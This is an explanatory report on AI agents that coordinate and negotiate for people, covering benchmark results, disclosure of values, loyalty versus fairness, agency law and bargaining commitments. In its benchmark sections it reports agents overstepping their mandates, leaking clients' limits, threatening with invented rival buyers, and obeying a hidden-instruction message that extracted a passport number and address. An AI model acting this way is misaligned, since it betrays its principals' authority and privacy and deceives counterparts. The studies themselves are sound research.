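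In the hardest scenario of the software release, appointing a leader without further guidance lowered the teams' scores from 65 to 38 per cent with Opus 5 and from 55 to 44 per cent with Sonnet 5. The scores rose to 95 and 96 per cent when the researchers told every agent the release manager's order of priority and had the leader drop the last item at the start. Opus 5 did equally well when its agents knew the order but had no leader. Sonnet 5 reached only 67 per cent that way, but 95 per cent when its agents also knew that they had to drop the last item. The researchers ran these versions only about five times per scenario. The coordinator scored 79 per cent but was never told the order, so its lower score does not show that teams are better at releasing software.

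Clearer instructions also improved results in the clinic. The researchers told agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from another caller, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, above both coordinators.

Neither remedy did as well in the group orders. Teams with rules against overriding others did much worse than the coordinator, and letting only a leader place the order helped no more than rerunning a failed attempt. A technical check that blocked the order until the agent placing it had read its messages was more effective. When the researchers reran failed attempts with this check, 73.1 per cent succeeded with Opus 5 and 62.3 per cent with Sonnet 5, compared with 45.5 and 30.3 per cent without it.

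Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of the scenarios, not including the software release, as a test called MAMUBench. The test is expensive to use because running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

### When agents know each other's values

Many failures in these teams came from information that did not reach the right agent. *Who Should Know What?* tests whether it helps to tell agents more about each other, using ten models in trading, bargaining and auctions. Mete Erdogan and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere gave agents one of three levels of information. At the lowest, agents knew only their own values. At the middle level, they also had a rough indication of the others' values, such as the order in which the other side ranked the goods. At the highest, they had the others' exact values. In the main experiments, all the agents in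 a game ran on the same model.

| Setting and measure | Model | Rough information | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, share of the largest possible gain | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Bargaining, Nash score from 0 to 1 | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
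| Auction, share of the largest possible gain | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

One of the trading markets is an example of how knowing exact values can reduce the total gain. A has two spare units of X and values each unit of X at 45 and each unit of Y at 55. B has two spare units of Y and values each unit of X at 95 and each unit of Y at 5. If they swap two for two, A gains 20 and B gains 180, for a total of 200. If A's agent knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still profit from giving two units of Y for one of X. In that trade, A gains 65 and B gains 85, for a total of 150.

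Erdogan and colleagues call such a proposal extractive because it raises one side's gain and lowers the total. In this market it also makes the gains much more equal. The Nash product rises from 3,600 to 5,525 and the smaller gain rises from 20 to 65, so the proposal is an improvement under both the Nash and egalitarian rules but a loss under the utilitarian score. The fall in the trading scores therefore does not show that exact values made the results less fair, although in other cases the gains did become less equal.

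The bargaining score does reward equality. It is 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)², where p is the agreed price, which lies between the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v. If the cost is $40 and the value $80, a price of $60 scores 1 and a price of $76 scores 0.36. Failing to agree scores 0. When agents had six messages, exact values improved the average score for seven of the ten models. But when GPT-5.1 agents had four messages, exact values raised their rate of agreement from 70 to 93.3 per cent and lowered the average score of their agreements from 0.84 to 0.24.

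With only two messages, the bargaining becomes an ultimatum game. GPT-5.1 agents that knew the exact values came very close to the textbook solution. In the deals they reached, sellers kept 97.3 per cent of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4 per cent when the buyer did. People would often refuse such offers. For several models, longer talks made the split more even.

Knowing the exact values reduced gains most in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price, and a matched pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the buyer's bid was at least the seller's asking price. The agents almost always formed the right pairs, but knowing the exact values encouraged both sides to ask for too much. Suppose an item is worth $80 to the buyer and costs the seller $40. If the buyer bids $50 and the seller asks $70, each is trying to secure $30 of a $40 gain, so they do not trade,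 which is the same failure as in the demand game. Knowing the exact values lowered gains for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Exact values became more useful as the choice of trades grew. With ten kinds of goods, nine models gained more with exact values than with only rankings. For GPT-5.1, the total rose from 63.8 to 80.4 per cent of the maximum. A ranking is enough to find a good swap of two goods, but not to find the best combination of ten.

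The researchers also tested a mediator with four models. It proposed a trade to maximise the total gain, which the two agents privately accepted or rejected. The mediator came close to the maximum when it knew the exact values, although on the same markets agents that negotiated directly did better with rankings. With less information, direct negotiation beat the mediator because the agents could learn from each other as they talked. The mediator had a different goal and procedure from the negotiating agents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who holds the information.

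### What each remedy asks of people

| Remedy | What people reveal | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| A shared rule agreed beforehand | Their values, if the rule compares utilities | The chance to insist on a rule that suits them better |
| A central allocator | Their wishes and limits, to one agent | An agent that represents only them |
| A designated leader | Enough about their needs for the leader to rank them | The final say over the resource |
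| Limits on disclosure | A ranking or a total instead of exact values | Gains that only exact values would uncover |

People will find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour. Once A and B know what an hour is worth to each of them, A has reason to argue for the utilitarian rule and B for the egalitarian one. Splitting the hours evenly avoids this argument and doesn't require them to disclose anything, but it produces 50 fewer units of total value than giving A everything. An order of priority like the release manager's requires someone with the authority to set it, and the person whose request comes last has to accept being last.

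A central allocator avoids clashes between agents, but its users must trust it with information they might hide from each other. It also has to balance conflicting requests, whereas most current systems are designed to satisfy one dominant user, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. Its performance may also fall as the group grows. In *Org-Agent* (2026), an ordinary agent's score on a meeting task fell by 4.58 points for each additional user, while the score of an agent designed for groups fell by 1.67. Both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so stronger models may do better. Competing companies may not accept a common allocator.

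If the agents have a designated leader, people still keep their own agents to argue for them. The leader helps most when nobody else is taking responsibility. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found this problem in teams working on software and consulting tasks, where agents were less likely to check the whole system for safety failures than an agent working alone. Making a leader responsible for safety made teams behave like a single agent again, as did a written specification from a coordinator, but group chats and mutual criticism did not do so reliably. The title alone achieves little, since naming one agent chief executive made hardly any difference when Anthropic had teams of agents build a computer game.

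Limits on disclosure protect people from counterparts who would use exact values against them, and for some models they also raise the total value. They are less suitable when there are many possible trades to search. Vaccari (2026) argues in *Market tallies* that a market sometimes needs only an aggregate figure to keep people honest. If a record shows that three of ten sellers have high-quality goods but four claim to, the mismatch exposes a false report without revealing any individual's quality. The record must come from a source other than the sellers' reports, and somebody has to certify it. Even then, buyers may crowd towards the same sellers unless the market also has a rule for assigning buyers to sellers.

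The mediator experiment suggests a way to combine two of these remedies. People could give their exact values to a neutral agent that shows the other participants only its proposal. But they would have a reason to misstate those values, and the experiment could not test whether they would do so because it supplied the true ones. Many agents would also have no exact values to give, as Anthropic's book market showed.

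## Loyalty to one's own side and fairness to the other

People who share a computing budget can agree on one rule for all their agents, but in an ordinary bargain each side sends its own agent, and the designer has to decide how much weight that agent should give the other side's interests. A purely loyal agent pursues only its principal's interests, within the law. A considerate agent also gives some weight to the other side's. An agent that faithfully copies its principal is as fair as the principal would be in person.

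### The case for each design

Supporters of purely loyal agents often worry that an agent will quietly serve someone else, such as a company that earns a commission from certain sellers. Liu lists Aguirre and colleagues (2020), Benthall and Shekman (2023), Kolt (2025), and Riedl and Desai (2025) among those who want AI agents to be fiduciaries, the legal term for people, such as trustees and lawyers, who must put someone else's interests before their own. A single loyalty also makes an agent easier to check, because it must justify every concession by the benefit to its principal.

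Loyal agents can especially help the weaker side. Zach Shefska, the chief executive of CarEdge, points out that a dealership negotiates every day, while the average buyer does so only occasionally. Interviewed by Kern (2026) for *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Shefska compares buyers' agents to the estate agents and lawyers people already hire. Shefska sells such agents, but the comparison is fair.

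The case for considerate agents is strongest when a small sacrifice by one side brings a large gain to the other. In the earlier chip-trading example, Ana could gain $3.80 and leave Ben with $0.40, or gain $3 and leave Ben with $4. Ana's agent would prefer the second trade if it valued a dollar for Ben at more than about 22 cents for Ana. If everybody's agent did this, and Ana was in Ben's position half the time, she would give up 80 cents in each trade in one half and gain $3.60 in each trade in the other. Fairness can therefore leave everyone better off, which was the second reason de Jong and colleagues gave in 2008 for building it into agents.

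The same weight has much less effect when two sides divide a fixed sum. With the illustrative acceptance rates used earlier for the ultimatum game, a selfish proposer offers 40 out of 100, and a considerate one offers the same unless it values the responder's money at more than 58 per cent of its own principal's.

Anthropic's book market compared the first two designs. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) reports that half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and replacing the company's cheapest model with a stronger one made about six times as much difference. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026) says some cooperative agents took books that their own principals ranked lower so that nobody would go without. Many people would do the same with a free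 book, but they would probably object if an agent negotiating over their house or salary was generous at their expense without asking.

An agent that faithfully copies its principal avoids that objection, because it gives up only what the principal would have given up. Two groups come closest to arguing for this design. De Melo and colleagues welcome the fair values that people put into their agents, and de Jong and colleagues wanted agents to match human expectations. The principal has to live with the result and with the counterpart's opinion of how the agent behaved. But a faithful copy of a ruthless person is ruthless. People also choose differently in person than when they give instructions, so it is not always clear which choices the agent should copy.

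### What the law asks of human agents

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, summarises the United States law on people who act for others. Liu draws five duties from it. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within the authority the principal has actually given, keep the principal's confidences, be candid, and work diligently.

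The *Restatement* also lets a principal consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, provided the agent acts in good faith and discloses the important facts when asking for consent. A seller can therefore tell an estate agent to prefer a young family to the highest bidder, but the estate agent cannot make that choice without the seller's consent. By analogy, a faithful copy is acceptable if the principal understands what it will give up. A considerate agent is harder to defend if the developer decided how much weight to give the counterpart's interests and never told the user.

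Lawyers have more detailed rules. Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, on which most American states base their own rules, the client decides whether to settle. The lawyer must keep the client's secrets but must not make a false statement of material fact to the other side. Under an official comment, statements about price, or about what a client would accept, ordinarily do not count as material fact. A lawyer could therefore say that a client wants at least $14,000 for a car when the client would take $12,000. Inventing a rival buyer would ordinarily break the rule. Some language-model agents have done something similar by threatening to turn to buyers who did not exist.

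The rules also forbid tactics whose only substantial purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden someone. A lawyer need not press for every advantage and may raise moral considerations when advising the client. The rules leave it to the clients to decide what division they will accept.

This arrangement works best when both sides have competent representation. Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the international negotiation competition, told the Financial Times that capable models could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. Colliander reports that the gap in bargaining power could widen if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources. If each agent were purely loyal to its own side, the side with the better model would then have the advantage.

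Human representatives also face checks that AI agents do not. Anthropic's researchers point out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

### Why an exact copy can serve its principal badly

Even if an agent knows its principal's preferences perfectly, the principal may do better with an agent that acts on different ones. Suppose the principal is the responder in an ultimatum game over $100 and has an alpha (the dislike of having less) of 0.6. By the threshold formula, the principal accepts any offer of at least $27.30. If the agent has the same preferences and a selfish proposer knows it, the proposer offers only $27.30. The principal's penalty for being behind is also about $27.30, so the deal has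 a utility of zero, the same as no deal.

An agent with an alpha of 4 refuses anything below $44.40. If the proposer believes this, the proposer offers $44.40, because keeping $55.60 is better than getting nothing. At the principal's own alpha of 0.6, the deal now has a utility of about 37.8. The principal therefore gains by sending an agent that refuses offers the principal would accept.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Thomas Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the seller can believe that the buyer will refuse to pay it. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept. An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet if its instructions are difficult to change and the other side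 can see this.

A program seems well suited to bargaining for someone, since it does not get tired or embarrassed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on groups of people and machines, describes delegation to an autonomous agent as a form of commitment that stops people from changing course during a game when they react emotionally to what others do.

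The exaggeration works only if the other side knows about it, and hidden delegation can hurt the person who delegates. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had people use delegates in the ultimatum game. When a responder used a delegate and the proposer could not observe the delegation, the responder's share fell, because people thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer.

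The proposer needs proof that the agent has an alpha of 4, since anyone could claim it. Shefska expects agents to identify themselves openly, and says that the companies Sierra and Meta have announced plans for a Personal Agent Protocol, which would let businesses recognise authorised agents. Such a system could prove whom an agent represents without proving what its instructions are.

The principal must also be unable to change those instructions, or at least appear to be. Otherwise the proposer can offer $28 and wait for the principal to give in. This requirement conflicts with the usual advice to let people correct their agents. A user who can approve a deal at the last moment can prevent a mistake, but can also abandon the commitment, so a counterpart who knows about the approval step has a reason to keep pressing for concessions.

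Concealing the principal's alpha is safer. A selfish proposer who knows only Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution of alphas offers a third of the sum, so an agent that conceals an alpha of 0.6 gets $33.30. This is more than the exposed copy gets, but less than the $44.40 the committed agent insists on. The committed agent makes more money overall only if more than three quarters of proposers notice its commitment, believe it and give way, because otherwise too many deals fail.

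### When both sides commit

A tactic that helps one side can hurt both if the other side copies it. In the earlier used-car example, the seller would accept as little as $12,000 and the buyer would pay up to $13,500. Suppose flexible agents agree on the midpoint, $12,750. The seller could instead order an agent never to go below $13,400, and the buyer could order one never to go above $12,100. The table shows what each side gains compared with no sale.

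| | Buyer's agent is flexible | Buyer's agent refuses to go above $12,100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent is flexible** | Seller $750, buyer $750 | Seller $100, buyer $1,400 |
| **Seller's agent refuses to go below $13,400** | Seller $1,400, buyer $100 | No sale |

Each side wants to commit if the other stays flexible, and to stay flexible if the other has already committed. This rewards whoever commits first. If both choose at the same time, the only equilibrium in which they behave alike is for each to commit with probability 13/15 (about 87 per cent). The sale then falls through about three quarters of the time, and each side gains $187 on average instead of $750.

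Commitments may be less destructive when people can break them by accepting a penalty, an option that software lacks if it can never back down. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models two sides who both try to commit and face a penalty for backing down that depends on what they demanded. As that penalty becomes very high, the model predicts a single result, in which the ratio between the two sides' gains is fixed. In the model, people who know each other well agree at once, although the model also allows for delays.

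Experiments suggest that people are more cautious about sending aggressive agents than theory predicts. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms chose whether to pay their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. A manager with a sales bonus produces more, and the rival is supposed to respond by producing less. Theory therefore predicts that both owners will add the bonus, although both then earn less than if neither had. Owners in the experiment rarely added it. Their caution made sense, because managers did not play as the theory predicted when only one had the bonus.

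Delegation can also help a proposer for a reason other than commitment. Fershtman and Gneezy found that proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, even though the delegate did not bind them to anything. Those delegates were people. In another bargaining experiment, players gave less to opponents labelled as AI, even when the AI was supposedly acting for a person, so a proposer who sends a program cannot count on the same advantage.

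### Can a ruthless agent exploit a fair one?

A principal might reasonably worry about sending a fair agent to bargain with a ruthless one, but how serious the danger is depends on the kind of fairness. An agent that adds half of the counterpart's payoff to its own would accept $1 out of $100, or even nothing, because it counts the counterpart's $99 as worth $49.50 to itself. An agent that counts each dollar it is behind as a loss of $0.60 (an alpha of 0.6) refuses anything below $27.30. Only the second agent defends its principal, so a designer who wants a considerate agent also has to limit what it will concede.

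A ruthless agent can also lose deals, because other agents often walk away from it. In Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a simple program that never conceded drove its counterpart away in 97 per cent of negotiations. It reached the right result without a breach of duty in 13 per cent, mostly when no acceptable deal existed. Liu had programmed the counterparts to leave after repeated hopeless proposals, so the 97 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often people would leave.

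One protection is conditional fairness, which means treating others fairly for as long as they do the same. Suppose two agents can split $100 evenly each time they meet, but one of them can take $80 once, after which the other refuses to deal with it again. Taking the $80 earns more on average than continuing to split evenly only if the chance of another meeting is below three in eight. The fair agent loses at most $30, because it gets $20 instead of $50 once and then stops dealing.

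But the agent has to recognise unfairness correctly. Separately trained agents sometimes mistake a different standard of fairness for cheating and punish it, which can leave both sides with very little. An agent that suspects everyone would make this mistake more often.

Conditional fairness also fails against a stranger who will never return. Reputation can help if the stranger's next counterpart learns what happened, but agents need identities they can't easily discard. Otherwise an owner can delete an agent and start again under a new name. Reliably linking agents to the people they represent would make this harder, but it could also expose private details of those people's dealings to everyone they bargain with.

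Market rules protect agents that have no history with each other and won't bargain again. An enforced rule against invented offers removes a dishonest agent's advantage over an honest one. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose deliberately designing markets for AI agents, including auctions that allocate resources fairly. Otherwise, they expect a vast agent economy to emerge spontaneously, closely linked to the human one and with a risk of greater inequality.

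It is unclear who would make and enforce such rules. In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Baronchelli argues that a few platforms will likely each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer to divide the powers of governance among different institutions, as existing markets do, and asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents could reach anyone with the authority to remedy the harm. A platform that earns money from one side of the market would also be a poor judge of fairness between the two sides.

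Finally, the principal can limit what the agent may agree to. In the 1970s and 1980s, the economist Bengt Holmström studied this problem for a principal who cannot see everything the agent sees, and who lets the agent choose from a permitted range of actions. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) summarises the result as saying that the principal should allow more discretion the more closely the agent's preferences match their own. A principal who does not know how readily an agent makes concessions should therefore permit only a narrow range of agreements.

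Even a crude limit can help the principal a good deal. The same reading list describes work by Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in which an agent searches for options and proposes one. With a well-chosen minimum standard, the principal can expect at least half of what they would get by seeing every option and choosing the best. But a ruthless counterpart can still drive the agent down to that minimum.

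### Anthropic's consultations with law firms

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been consulting law firms. According to Colliander's account of the report, the company wants to learn how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The information comes from people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

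凤凰网 reports that the company is also studying what "negotiation norms" its models should follow when they deal with each other. The company is considering how often an agent should consult its user during negotiations, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. An agent needs enough suspicion to resist manipulation, but too much can make it refuse good deals or mistake honest disagreement for an attack.

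Anthropic has also explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares it to a power of attorney. It could record the user's consent to treating the other side fairly, which would answer the objection that the agent is giving away the user's money without permission. It would also help settle later disputes about the agent's authority. It would not be a commitment in Schelling's sense if the user could replace it at any time or the other side never saw it.

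### A test of consent, privacy and authority

A signed mandate is useful only if the agent follows it. SovereignNegotiation-Bench tests this in 252 situations, such as refunds, hospital bills, rental deposits and private sales. The counterpart uses seven different tactics in each situation, one per run, which makes 1,764 scenarios. The counterpart and the principal are simple programs that follow fixed rules, so Liu can attribute differences in the results to the agent rather than to an unpredictable opponent.

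The mandate gives the agent two thresholds. The agent may accept on its own any offer above the higher one, must ask the principal about anything between the two, and must refuse anything below the lower one. In 28 per cent of scenarios, it also needs permission to share certain documents. In 30 per cent, the principal raises the lower threshold during the talks. In 10 per cent, no acceptable deal exists, so the agent has to walk away.

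An agent succeeds if it reaches the right result, stays within its authority and reveals nothing it should keep secret. The best of 17 open-weight models succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios and the worst in 6 per cent. A rule-based program succeeded in 92 per cent, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built. Depending on the model, agents accepted a deal or shared a document without the required approval in 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations. After the principal raised the limit, 13 per cent of agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

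Sixteen of the 17 models revealed their client's limit more often than they broke it. In one case, an agent asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but added that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145, and the provider gave exactly $145.

The counterpart's tactics varied widely in their effect. The table compares each tactic with a baseline in which the counterpart cooperated and the models succeeded in 38 per cent of scenarios on average.

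| Tactic | Change in success rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a message | −12 |
| Refusing to move | −9 |
| Opening with a very low offer | −7 |
| Asking for private information on a pretext | −3 |
| False deadline | 0 |
| Invented law or policy | +1 |

Hidden instructions lowered the agents' success rate most on average. One message, presented as a compliance check, told AI agents to confirm the customer's passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both. Very low opening offers and refusals to change position also clearly lowered the success rate. When an institution refused to change its position, agents could always take the matter to a higher level, but they did so in only 56 per cent of these cases. False deadlines and invented rules had almost no effect.

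Liu tried three remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of the agent's duties made no significant difference. Li and Shi's loyalty prompt reduced breaches, but it cut the agreement rate from 59 to 26 per cent and lowered the success rate. Software that blocked unauthorised steps prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not stop disclosures, because it did not check the agent's messages. Consent and price limits are therefore easier to enforce from outside the model than confidentiality.

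The success rates probably understate what the strongest commercial models can do, because the models tested had at most 120 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and most answered without reasoning step by step. The benchmark also measures only an agent's duties to its principal, so an agent could get a perfect score while taking as much as it could from the counterpart. Liu designed a check for false claims to the counterpart but did not use it in these results.
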